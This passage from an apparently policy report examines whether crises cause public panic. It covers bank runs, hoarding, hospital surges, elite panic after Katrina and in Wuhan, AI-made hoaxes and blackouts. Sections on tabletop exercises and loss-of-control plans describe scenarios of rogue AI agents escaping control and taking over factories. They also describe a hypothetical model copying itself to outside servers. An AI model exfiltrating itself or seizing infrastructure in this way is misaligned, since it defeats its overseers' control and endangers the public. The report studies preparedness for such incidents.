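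*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates bank runs using language models as depositors. In each round, they see the bank's condition, the previous round's withdrawals and their neighbours' posts, then decide whether to withdraw. This kind of simulation can show how the shape of a network changes the spread of a run, but not how many real customers would join, because nobody has established that simulated depositors are as slow to move their savings as real ones.

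Software could also remove the slowness altogether. The Financial Stability Board suggests that companies may let AI systems read the news and social media and move deposits semi-automatically. A forged story could then trigger withdrawals without convincing a person. If several large depositors used similar systems, they could start a run before anyone felt afraid.

### Fuel queues and empty shelves

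The same reasoning applies to goods that shops stock for an ordinary day's customers. On May 7, 2021, the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline from Texas to New Jersey after criminals locked its business computers with ransomware. The pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company restarted it on May 12, but by then drivers had emptied thousands of petrol stations. GasBuddy, a firm that tracks fuel prices, estimated that demand on the Monday after the shutdown was about 20 percent higher than a week earlier nationwide and about 40 percent higher in five south-eastern states. At the worst point, around 70 percent of stations in North Carolina had no fuel.

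A little extra buying per person can cause a fuel shortage. Imagine a town with 1,000 cars, each with a 50-litre tank that is half full on average. Each car uses 5 litres a day, so the town's stations normally sell 5,000 litres a day. When drivers hear about the shutdown, they top up until the average tank is three-quarters full. That takes an extra 12,500 litres, or two and a half days' supply, without anyone filling a jerrycan. A driver who expects the pumps to be empty tomorrow is right to fill up today. The fuel still exists, but a nurse with an empty tank can't get to work while her neighbour's full car sits in the drive.

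Some stations would have run out anyway, because the pipeline was shut for five days. But many also ran dry in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea, and that gives some idea of the effect of buying. Counting only the fuel that an attack on infrastructure cuts off would therefore underestimate the harm.

Something similar happened in British shops in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The market research firm Kantar, which tracks what British households buy, found that most shoppers added a few items and went to the shops more often, making some 15 million more supermarket trips in one week than in the same week of February. Only about 3 percent of the people who bought dried pasta took home extraordinary quantities, although photographs of trolleys full of toilet paper had suggested that a few greedy customers stripped the shelves. The British Retail Consortium estimated that households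 had £1 billion more food at home than three weeks earlier, which is about £36 for each of roughly 28 million households.

Part of the extra demand came from people eating lunch and using the toilet at home instead of at work, rather than from hoarding. The American manufacturer Georgia-Pacific estimated that a household in which everyone stayed home would use about 40 percent more toilet paper than usual.

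Empty shelves usually do less lasting harm than a bank run. In 2020, factories were still working, people could eat only so much food, and shops had mostly restocked within weeks, whereas a bank that has sold its loans at a loss can't get them back. Hoarding is more serious when someone else urgently needs the goods. At the end of that February, the US surgeon general pleaded with the public to stop buying face masks because health workers might not be able to get them.

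### Crowded hospitals and unadvised evacuation

Hospitals also plan for a usual number of arrivals. On March 20, 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. About 5,500 people sought medical care. Roughly 1,000 were moderately ill or worse, and the others had mild symptoms or none. Most patients made their own way to hospital, so ambulance crews could not triage them first.

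St. Luke's International Hospital, close to several of the affected stations, received 640 patients that day. Its doctors classed five as critical, 107 as moderate and 528 as mild. The mild cases typically had narrowed pupils and other eye symptoms that sarin causes, so the term "worried well", which writers often use for such patients, is unfair to many of them. Someone whose sight was dimming after riding a contaminated train could not know whether their symptoms would get worse, so going to hospital was the right decision. The hospital filled up because so many people made that decision.

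The clearest harm from the surge was to the staff. Patients arrived with sarin on their clothes, and nearly a quarter of the St. Luke's employees who answered a later survey reported symptoms. There is no good evidence that anybody died because the hospital was full. If there had been 100 critical patients instead of five, a queue of 528 mild cases could well have led to deaths.

In September 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread its glowing caesium among family and neighbours. Four people died. When the news came out, about 112,000 people went to be checked for radiation, and doctors found that 249 of them, about one in 450, were contaminated.

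Most of them had good reason to get checked. Radiation is invisible, the caesium had passed from hand to hand for two weeks, and only a check could show whether someone was contaminated. Proof of being clean was also useful, because hotels and others elsewhere in Brazil had begun turning away people from Goiânia. Of the first 60,000 people screened, about 5,000 reportedly had complaints such as rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea without being contaminated. Among that many people in a hot city, a good number will have a rash or an upset stomach in any week. Some writers attribute the complaints to fear, which may explain some of them.

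People can also crowd the roads. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave, about 3,400 people in all. A telephone survey by the sociologist Cynthia Flynn for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that about 144,000 people had left, or 39 percent of those living within 15 miles.

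Their reasons resemble those of the bank's depositors. Most said the situation seemed dangerous and the information confusing, and about three-quarters said they wanted to avoid the confusion or danger of a forced evacuation. They expected the roads to be worse later, so they left early. The plant released little radiation, and in hindsight most gained nothing by leaving, but officials were publicly worried about a hydrogen explosion. The evacuation went smoothly and cost people mainly hotel bills and lost wages. In a faster accident, 140,000 people who were in no immediate danger could have blocked the roads for the 3,400 who were.

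### What stops a run

People in a run are acting sensibly, so telling them to calm down does little good, and the remedies that work change their incentives instead.

For banks, the main remedy is deposit insurance. In the worked example, if the government promises each depositor £100 whatever happens, nobody gains by being first in the queue. The promise costs nothing if people believe it. If all 100 depositors ran anyway, the government would have to find £2,800, which Diamond points out it could raise through taxes. He adds that insurance can encourage recklessness if regulators are lax, because depositors no longer need to care how the bank uses their money.

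Deposit insurance covers deposits only up to a limit, so it did little for Silicon Valley Bank. On Sunday, March 12, 2023, US authorities announced that they would protect all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. Large depositors at other banks had no such promise, and the unusual outflows continued through Monday and then stopped.

A bank can also stop a run by suspending withdrawals. If the bank in the example refuses to pay anyone after the 38th withdrawal, the other 62 depositors will eventually get all their money, and if they know this, they have no reason to hurry. Diamond shows that the threat of suspension alone can be enough to prevent a run. But the bank must know how many people really need cash, since the 39th person in the queue may have rent to pay. If customers only suspect that a freeze is coming, they have a new reason to withdraw their money before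 it starts.

Shops and petrol stations can ration what they sell. In March 2020, British supermarkets limited customers to two or three of each item. Such limits stop bulk buying, but they affect few of the people who buy one extra packet, and Kantar's figures suggest that those people did most to empty the shelves. The limits may help more by reassuring customers that something will be left tomorrow. For fuel, a minimum purchase makes more sense than a maximum, because it keeps out drivers whose tanks are nearly full. Several American states imposed a minimum during the fuel shortage of 1979.

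Hospitals can't turn people away unseen, so they sort them by urgency (triage) and send the mild cases elsewhere to wait. St. Luke's put many of them in its chapel. Goiânia's authorities did most of the screening in a football stadium, away from the hospital beds. Either arrangement works better if patients can wash and change their clothes before they come in.

Clear information can stop people from evacuating without being advised to, if it covers those who should stay as well as those who should go. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. A father of three who lived six miles away had to decide for himself whether his family was really safer than one a mile closer, and leaving was the cautious choice.

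## What officials and companies do when they expect panic

Officials' assumptions about how the public will behave affect their decisions in planning for emergencies, even when those assumptions are wrong. In the 1950s the head of the US Federal Civil Defense Administration wrote that "like the A-bomb, panic is fissionable" and that mass panic might be the cheapest way to win a war. Palladium's essay *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces the belief in mass panic to the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued in 1895 that people in a crowd lose their judgement and catch emotions from one another like a disease. Anyone who believes this has a reason to keep bad news quiet. If the belief is false, withholding the news prevents no panic and deprives people of a warning they could have used.

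### Elite panic

Lee Clarke and Caron Chess coined the term "elite panic". Their paper *Elites and Panic* (2008) describes three ways elites can be connected to panic: they may fear that the public will panic, cause a panic, or panic themselves. Kathleen Tierney, another disaster sociologist, defines elite panic by its symptoms: fear of social disorder; fear of poor people, minorities and immigrants; an obsession with looting; readiness to use deadly force; and acting on rumour. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean harmful overreaction by officials or other powerful people who expect the public to panic.

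The harm usually comes about like this:

1. Officials expect disorder, often because of a rumour.
2. They withhold a warning or soften it, and people lose time.
3. They move police, soldiers and vehicles from rescue work to guarding property.
4. People whom a warning or a rescue team would have saved are hurt or die.

Withholding a warning and redeploying the police are separate mistakes, and many disasters involve only one. After the 1964 Alaska earthquake, for example, the Anchorage police suspended search and rescue and hastily deputised volunteers to guard against a crime wave, while most residents were helping with the emergency.

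Residents, like officials, can overestimate the risk of looting. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) notes that some people ignore evacuation warnings because they want to protect their homes from looters. The paper also explains why experience seldom corrects this belief. If the National Guard arrives and nobody loots, officials and reporters credit the Guard, although there would probably have been no looting anyway.

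### Hurricane Katrina

When Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, the levees around New Orleans failed and most of the city flooded. Tens of thousands of people took refuge in the Superdome stadium, the Convention Center and other places without working toilets or enough food. Governor Kathleen Blanco at first made search and rescue the top priority, but within three days, according to Tierney and colleagues, she and Mayor Ray Nagin had ordered police to pursue lawbreakers instead. Blanco also warned looters that National Guard troops with experience in Iraq had arrived with M-16 rifles, and that "they're locked and loaded."

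By then, stories of extreme violence were spreading. The police chief, Eddie Compass, said that people were raping babies in the Superdome, and Nagin told Oprah Winfrey's television audience that "hooligans" there were killing and raping people. But state officials recovered ten bodies from the Superdome and its surroundings and four from the Convention Center, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Katrina Takes a Toll on Truth, News Accuracy*. Of the 841 hurricane-related deaths Louisiana had recorded by the time of the article, four were from gunshots.

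In *Myth Making in New Orleans*, the reporter Thevenot later traced how such a story had got into his own newspaper. National Guard soldiers had told him about bodies in a freezer at the Convention Center, but a Guard review found that none of them had seen the bodies. They had heard the story in a food line at a nearby casino that police and troops were using as a staging area. As in 1938, people with no reason to lie passed on what they had heard, and it looked like fact once it was in print.

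*A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the US House committee that investigated the response to Hurricane Katrina, concludes that exaggerated reports of violence, which the mayor and police chief had helped to spread, delayed relief by scaring away truck and bus drivers. Safety fears also led a federal medical team to leave the Superdome and some rescue crews to stop work. On August 30, when the city badly needed working phones, the telephone company BellSouth evacuated its main exchange because of reports of violence.

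On September 4, police responding to a report that officers were under fire shot six unarmed people on and around the Danziger Bridge, killing two. Wen (2024) writes in *Hurricane Katrina's Folk Devils* that both police and white vigilantes targeted Black survivors. Tierney and colleagues note that captions on press photographs had already described Black people carrying goods as "looting" and white people doing the same as "finding" supplies.

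Some of the disorder was real. The Select Committee found that people had looted, some for food and medicine and others for televisions. Police officers also broke into shops for supplies, and some were investigated for stealing cars. But state police said that major looting was mostly confined to the Canal Street area and had ended by August 30. If so, the order to switch from rescue to law enforcement came after the worst of the looting was over. In one Mississippi county, looting and other security problems largely disappeared once the authorities had handed out food, ice and water.

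It is hard to say how many deaths elite panic caused. Tierney and colleagues write that the redeployment directly affected stranded people's chances of survival, but they give no estimate and call their analysis preliminary. The Coast Guard and other organisations went on rescuing people, and the Select Committee thought that moving police back to law enforcement helped to restore order. Many deaths had other causes. The levees were not built for the most severe hurricanes. Nagin and Blanco had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but ordered a mandatory evacuation only 19 hours before it. Most of the people who drowned on the first day would have drowned even if officials had trusted the public completely.

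Compass did harm by telling the public too much too soon, and his stated motive also fits the theory badly. He said months later that he had repeated the rumours because he "didn't want people to think we were trying to cover anything up", according to Media Myth Alert, W. Joseph Campbell's blog.

Expecting looting is sometimes reasonable. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, people looted on a large scale on the Caribbean island of St. Croix, though not in the other places the storm hit. Quarantelli attributed the looting to the near-total destruction, a government that had stopped functioning, and older resentments over class and race. The islanders also had no idea when help would come, and officials can reduce that kind of uncertainty by talking to people.

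### Six days in January 2020

Police deployments were central to the harm in New Orleans. In the first weeks of Covid-19, the main problem was silence.

On January 14, 2020, the head of China's National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial health officials in a confidential teleconference that the new coronavirus was the "most severe challenge since SARS in 2003" and that they should prepare for a pandemic. The next day, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention internally began its highest level of emergency response, but the same day the head of its emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. The commission also sent provincial officials 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed". President Xi Jinping did not warn the public until January 20. By then, Wuhan had hosted a banquet for tens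 of thousands of people, and millions had begun travelling through the city for the Lunar New Year.

The Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* bases this account on leaked documents. It reports that more than 3,000 people were infected during almost a week of public silence. A warning would not have prevented all of those infections. One study found that acting a week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds, but that estimate assumes people would have kept their distance, worn masks and travelled less.

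The delay shows officials withholding a warning, but it is weak evidence of elite panic because the documents do not state a motive. The Associated Press mentions a wish to avoid panic. The political scientist Daniel Mattingly thought the leadership wanted to avoid trouble before two big political meetings in March. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that health officials who raise the alarm too early lose credibility, and Ray Yip, a former head of the US CDC's office in China, called it "not an unreasonable" delay. Lower-level officials feared their superiors. Wuhan's mayor said he could release information only with authorisation, and police had punished eight doctors for spreading rumours.

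More direct evidence of worry about panic comes from inside Wuhan's hospitals. Palladium quotes a nurse who wrote that month that the authorities had told her hospital's managers not to let staff wear protective clothing "because it might stir up panic." The account is second-hand, but it gives both the decision and the motive. The likely harm is that staff without protection would catch the disease and pass it on to patients. Chinese officials later asked visiting experts from the World Health Organization to help them tell the public "without causing panic."

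American politicians gave the same reason. Axios' *Trump told Bob Woodward he intentionally played down coronavirus threat* (2020) reported that on March 19, 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked playing the virus down "because I don't want to create a panic." The radio network NPR, introducing a report by Keith (2020), said that this explanation did not ring true given his messaging over the previous four years. He also had other reasons to play the virus down, including a falling stock market and an election in November. Saying "I didn't want to cause a panic" lets a politician claim to have protected people, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking. But Trump's political opponents were saying similar things. When the CDC told Americans to prepare for serious disruption, Chicago's Democratic mayor, Lori Lightfoot, objected to suggesting "that there's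 a reason for them to be fearful."

Palladium concludes that the feared panic "never materialized" and that it never does. The first claim is roughly right if panic means people trampling or abandoning one another, though shoppers did empty the shelves. The second is too strong. The essay concedes that epidemics may differ from other disasters, because people who help a stranger may be infected. It relies on the historian Samuel Cohn, who searched records of epidemics over some 2,000 years and found that few had led to violence before the nineteenth century. After that, cholera, smallpox and plague sometimes did. Many cholera rioters attacked doctors and officials because they suspected them of killing the poor, and secrecy is unlikely to have reassured them.

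### A loose term, and some good reasons for caution

"Elite panic" is an odd phrase for researchers who had spent decades asking journalists to be careful with the word "panic". A governor who sends police after looters is panicking only in the everyday sense, since she isn't fleeing or pushing anyone aside. Disaster researchers object when reporters use the word that way about a crowd. Clarke and Chess call their own argument "evocative, not definitive".

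The term "elite panic" is also so loose that the charge is too easy to make. It can cover both officials who keep quiet about a virus and officials who repeat every rumour on television. To support the charge, a critic needs evidence that officials expected the public to panic or riot, that this expectation changed what they did, and that the change hurt people. The evidence from New Orleans is fairly good on all three points, although officials there feared crime more than panicked flight. For China's leaders, there is good evidence of harm but little evidence that they expected panic or riots.

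Choosing words carefully can be sensible even for someone who thinks panic is a myth, because a clumsy announcement can start a bank run or a needless evacuation among calm people. That danger can justify waiting an hour, or even a day, to decide who needs to act, check the facts and prepare instructions, but it doesn't justify telling people that a risk is low after telling colleagues that it is severe.

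### What officials did in AI exercises

No government has yet had to warn its people about an AI system that nobody controls, so the nearest evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts talk through their response to an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the American research organisation RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours.

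In the first half, they faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In two of the four exercises, participants chose to discuss the public. At first they wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred plan. After they learned about the rogue AI, they also asked how people might help themselves. They wanted ready-made plans for telling the public about the danger, but could not agree on what to ask people to do. Some favoured a kind of civil defence in which civilians might destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country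 needed to end the crisis.

This is mild evidence that expecting panic influences how American policy experts think about AI emergencies. It is not evidence of elite panic, because the participants wanted to tell the public more, and no withheld warning harmed anyone in the game. The sample was also small, and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, 11 of them in a single exercise. Smith and colleagues do not report which two groups raised the subject.

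The disagreement over civilians matters more than the remark about panic. The missile alert in Hawaii showed that people who receive a warning need to know exactly what to do, and a government can't tell them if it hasn't decided whether householders should smash their delivery robots, unplug them or leave them alone. The government may also have trouble sending the warning. Participants in one exercise pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, making ordinary communication unreliable.

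*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed AI model, to carry out cyberattacks. Later a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so the government could not control it by pressuring the developer.

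In the game, the officials judged that specific, practical information for those most exposed was more useful than broad warnings or silence. This agrees well with research on warnings, but nobody tested the messages on the hospitals or companies that would have received them. Their judgement also applies best to a cyberattack, where a government may be able to work out which organisations run the vulnerable software. If the danger were an AI system that might turn up anywhere, the most exposed group could be the whole population.

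The exercises also produced reasons for silence unrelated to panic. Ministers had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, so acting against it meant admitting that they had failed to govern it. Participants also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks widely or only with trusted allies. A minister could hide either concern by citing a fear of public panic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

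### What the emergency plans cover

Several groups have published plans for an AI loss-of-control emergency. Their top recommendations are mostly about informing governments and stopping the AI system.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) makes 12 headline recommendations to governments and AI developers. These include a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and faster ways to contain a system. One is to share more information among "all stakeholders", which could include the public, but none is specifically about warning the public.

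*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for containing the AI system, removing the threat, and recovering afterwards. Its sequence of steps follows a US government guide to computer-security incidents, its automatic "circuit breakers" resemble stock market halts and emergency nuclear reactor shutdowns, and its increasingly strong measures draw on theories of military escalation. These are sensible models for stopping a machine, and a company's IT team can isolate an infected server without considering how a town will react. But they are less helpful for predicting how people will behave in the meantime, which is what disaster researchers study.

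For the worst incidents in the framework, Gruetzemacher would have governments shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He warns that losing power could directly threaten life support for billions of people. A mistaken shutdown on that scale could do far more harm than any crowd. But it would not be elite panic if officials ordered it because they feared the AI system rather than the public.

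Anyone planning such a shutdown would need to decide how to tell the public about it. People would need to know how long it might last, whether their water was safe, and where to take a relative who depends on a ventilator. Officials would have to send those messages before cutting the power, or by some means that doesn't need the network. They would also need a way to announce that the shutdown had been a mistake, a step missing from Hawaii's missile checklist for false alarms.

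### Why companies stay quiet

Governments may not know enough to warn anyone. In the RAND Europe exercises, governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and participants worried that the developer's risk assessments would be biased. Fear of panic could keep a company quiet, as it did the utility at Three Mile Island, but AI developers have usually given other reasons for staying quiet.

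In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it was concerned that people would use it maliciously. It released the model that November. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. Executives told their staff and board but not the public. The New York Times reported in 2024 that they had kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual and so saw no threat to national security. Neither explanation involves panic. In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies gave a commercial explanation for the industry's secrecy, arguing in an open letter that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

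What a company hides, and from whom, can help distinguish these motives. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has copied itself to outside servers through a flaw in widely used software. A company worried about security would keep the flaw secret until others could fix it, but it could still tell the government everything and tell the public that an incident had happened. A company worried about panic would tell the government but hide the incident from the public. A company worried about its share price would prefer that neither found out. Security would no longer be a reason for silence once everyone had installed the fix.

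A company can sincerely hold more than one of these reasons, but they call for different remedies. Disaster research might persuade an executive who honestly expects panic. Somani and colleagues' proposals for mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection are more promising when the executive expects a lawsuit, because disaster research wouldn't address that fear. A scenario can have a developer hide an escaped model for three weeks without anyone, inside or outside the company, believing the public will panic.

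## AI misuse scenarios: faked emergencies, infrastructure attacks and engineered disease

Some methods of misuse depend more than others on the public's reaction. A forged picture of an explosion does harm only through how people and organisations respond to it. An attack on the power grid does damage directly, and a frightened public may add to it. An engineered virus kills people whether or not they are afraid. If AI scenarios do rely on mass panic, that reliance should be easiest to find in the ones about fakes.

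### Faked emergencies

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, review cases in which AI-made images passed for evidence. They write that a fake disaster photo causes disruption "when audiences act before geolocation and local source confirmation", that is, before anyone has worked out where the picture comes from and asked people there. Their account assumes that people skip the milling seen in Hawaii, but not that they panic.

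On the morning of May 22, 2023, a fake photograph of smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with a claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) calls this possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. An Associated Press fact check in the Dumas Clarion reported that gold and US government bonds, which investors buy when they are worried, also rose briefly. Tom Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact found that the building in the picture was not the Pentagon and that local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes.

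*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the result of the Pentagon image as "brief public panic", but the reactions it mentions are thousands of shares on social media and a dip in stock futures. Sharing a post and selling stocks are not panic in the sense used here, so the harm from the image is almost unchanged under the removal test.

Some of the selling may have been automated. An analyst told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by VOA, that trading "machines picked up on it" and that the fall was small for such alarming news. This is only one analyst's interpretation, but a similar episode ten years earlier supports it. On April 23, 2013, someone with access to the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely announced that explosions at the White House had injured the president. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports that users retweeted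 the message about 4,000 times in under a minute. The market lost about 1 percent, or $130 billion, in a couple of minutes and recovered about as fast, too quickly for most people to have read the news and placed an order.

The 2013 message had no picture, yet it moved prices about three times as far as the 2023 one. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that a trusted sender helps a hoax more than a convincing image does.

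After a small earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England in December 2025, a picture circulated that appeared to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and the passengers did nothing except wait. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), the fake delayed 32 services.

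A minister, Lord Hendy, later defended the decision in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). He said Network Rail had treated the image like any unconfirmed report from the public and had stopped trains while it checked cameras, sensors and drivers' accounts. This seems right, because a train on a broken bridge would be far worse than 32 late trains. But it also means that a hoaxer can stop a railway without frightening any passengers. John Oxley argues in *How AI hoaxes could move markets* that a trick that stops trains could also work on investors. The comparison is loose, because a railway has to stop for an unconfirmed report, while an investor who sells on a false one can lose money and so has a reason to check.

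The police are in a similar position to the railway. In "swatting", a caller reports an invented shooting or bomb to send armed officers to somebody's home or school. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reports that swatters increasingly use AI-made voices and sound effects, which make the calls remarkably believable. Swatting could kill people even before AI. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead an unarmed man, Andrew Finch, at his front door after a hoax call. The hoax led to his death by deceiving trained professionals who couldn't safely ignore it, without any public panic.

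### The airport in Guadalajara

The best evidence that AI fakes can make a crowd run comes from Mexico. On February 22, 2026, the army killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as "El Mencho", the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. His followers blocked roads, burned vehicles and attacked security forces in about 20 states, and more than 70 people died. People posted false reports that gunmen had seized the airport in Guadalajara, the capital of Jalisco, along with fake images of a plane burning on the runway. Gottesdiener and Eschenbacher (2026) report in *After killing of top drug lord, cartels use fake news* that users shared such images tens of thousands of times. Researchers told them that the cartel had spread some of the material to look stronger than it was.

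Fortune (2026) reported that videos showed people sprinting through the airport "in panic". Serendipia's *Violence after the death of El Mencho* (2026) cites local reports of a "brief stampede" there and attributes it to social media rumours, since nobody had attacked the terminal.

This is weak evidence of panic. Neither account mentions anyone being trampled, pushed aside or injured. It is also hard to separate the fakes from the real events. Smoke really was rising over another city in the state, and the cartel is known for extreme violence, so a traveller who heard that gunmen were in the building had good reason to run. Even if everyone who ran panicked, they added no deaths to the recorded toll.

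Most people seem to have stayed at home. The authorities had told residents to shelter in place, and the false posts gave them another reason to do so. Sarai Olguín, a student in Guadalajara, told the Associated Press that the posts "helped take care of people even though they sowed immense fear" (Newsday, 2026).

AI also accounted for only part of the false information. The Mexican government presented a university's analysis of 200 to 500 troublesome posts. Nearly a quarter of them, or about 125 at most, were AI-manipulated or otherwise fabricated. Many of the others were misleading or lacked context.

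The fakes may have harmed the security response more than the public. Jane Esberg, who studies how Mexican criminal groups use social media, told Gottesdiener and Eschenbacher that the campaign made it hard to establish the scale of the violence and what the security forces were facing. A commander who sends soldiers to an airport because of a false report that it has been seized has fewer to send to a real roadblock.

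### Why fakes seldom start a stampede

A faked picture of an emergency works best on people who are somewhere else, because the people who would need to flee are usually the best placed to check whether it is real. In October 2026, a man in Inner Mongolia photographed a real hospital, used an AI tool to add a fire, and posted the result to attract attention. Zhang (2026), in the Beijing News, reports that people viewed, shared and commented on it before the police established that there was no fire. The report doesn't mention any patients fleeing, and anyone inside could see and smell that the building wasn't burning.

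That protection is weaker when the supposed danger could be just out of sight, such as a gunman in the next hall. But a packed crowd like the one in Turin in 2017 is vulnerable to much simpler tricks than an AI-made image.

The record of AI fakes is biased in two directions. Wu and colleagues note that individual case reports can't show how common such incidents are. A fake that nobody believes rarely makes the news, so a list of famous cases exaggerates the typical effect. But most known hoaxes were crude. Newer image generators can keep people and objects consistent across several pictures, so one forger can produce images that look like photographs of the same event by different witnesses. Wu and colleagues warn that agreement between such images is weak evidence that the event happened.

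News organisations do not always catch fakes. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) found that five British outlets had illustrated a real earthquake with pictures that were very probably AI-generated. If outlets made the same mistake with a false alarm, people who checked the news could find it confirmed.

### The critique of "cyber-doom"

The argument that security scenarios wrongly assume social collapse is older than the debate about AI. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) applied disaster research to stories in which hackers bring down a country's infrastructure. He opens by describing war games about attackers "causing chaos in our streets at home due to sudden crashes" in essential services. He also cites a 2010 book by the former White House official Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, in which an attack wrecks American infrastructure in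 15 minutes and kills thousands.

Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, accepts for the sake of argument that hackers could do all this, but concludes from wartime bombing, blackouts, September 11 and Hurricane Katrina that economic or social collapse probably wouldn't follow. This makes his argument more useful for AI scenarios than the usual objection that hackers aren't good enough, because a more capable attacker could make that objection obsolete but wouldn't change how neighbours treat each other during a blackout.

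His main example is the blackout of August 2003, which left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power for up to two days. A sociologist who walked around New York found no panic or spike in crime. Within minutes, residents were directing traffic at junctions where the lights had failed.

Many people at first feared that terrorists had caused the 2003 blackout, but while they waited to find out, they were as calm as if they had known it was an accident. This partly answers defenders of doom scenarios who object that people would react differently to a deliberate attack. Theorists of strategic bombing made the same objection after New York had a series of blackouts in the 1930s without much disorder.

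Lawson writes that few if any people died because of the 2003 blackout, and notes one report of eleven deaths. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected for the time of year. In 2012 they estimated that it had caused about 90 extra deaths in that city alone, most of them from disease. The blackout was therefore much deadlier than Lawson's evidence suggested, but panic still had little to do with it.

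The New York blackout of July 1977 doesn't fit Lawson's claim that people came together when the lights went out. Looters and rioters damaged some 1,600 shops, and police arrested more than 3,700 people. Looting is not panic, but it is not absurd for a scenario to expect disorder after an attack on the grid. Lawson also says that communities with weak local government and economic hardship cope worse, and New York in 1977 was close to bankruptcy and had high unemployment.

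### Spain, Portugal and the November outages

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday, and most of the more than 50 million people there did not get it back until that night or the next morning. This blackout is a better test for an age of smartphones than the American one in 2003, because card payments and mobile networks also failed. Rail staff and emergency crews helped about 35,000 people off stranded trains. Shoppers bought water, candles and battery radios. In Madrid, bystanders directed traffic, as New Yorkers had during the earlier blackout.

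Spanish and Portuguese news reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, including three members of a family in Galicia who apparently died from generator fumes. None of the deaths resulted from crowd panic. Many people suspected a cyberattack that afternoon, and some politicians publicly speculated about one, so the episode is further evidence against the idea that people panic when they suspect an attack. Investigators later blamed a cascade of excessive voltage and found no sign of an attack.

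A cluster of American outages in November 2026 is a poorer test of how people cope without heat, water or food, because none of the outages cut off a city's supply of these. Within a week, faults hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network failure led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

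The November outages do show how harm can occur without an attacker or a frightened public. AI tools have found many software flaws, organisations are hurrying to patch them, and a hasty patch can break the system it was meant to protect. The director of national intelligence blamed the security agency's outage on such patching. Like Network Rail, the agency disrupted its own service by taking a precaution.

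### Days without power, and weeks

A blackout becomes more dangerous as supplies run out. For the first day or two, people have food and medicine at home, water towers still hold some pressure, and hospitals run on diesel generators, but most mobile phone masts have only a few hours of battery power. After a week, hospitals need diesel delivered by lorry from a depot whose pumps may need electricity. A 2011 study by the German parliament's technology assessment office concluded that within days of the start of a long blackout over a large area, the authorities could no longer guarantee people the essentials of life.

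Lawson's blackouts all ended before that point. The longer outages on record are less reassuring, though not because people panicked. In 1998, central Auckland, New Zealand, lost most of its power for about five weeks. Most people who worked there moved to offices elsewhere or worked from home, which was possible because the suburbs still had electricity.

Puerto Rico had no such refuge nearby when Hurricane Maria destroyed its grid in September 2017. Some homes waited almost a year for power. Researchers led by Nishant Kishore surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of 2017. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 793 to 8,498, and it covers the storm as well as the blackout. About a third of the deaths the households reported involved delayed or interrupted medical care, which can kill people even when everyone stays calm, as when a dialysis clinic closes.

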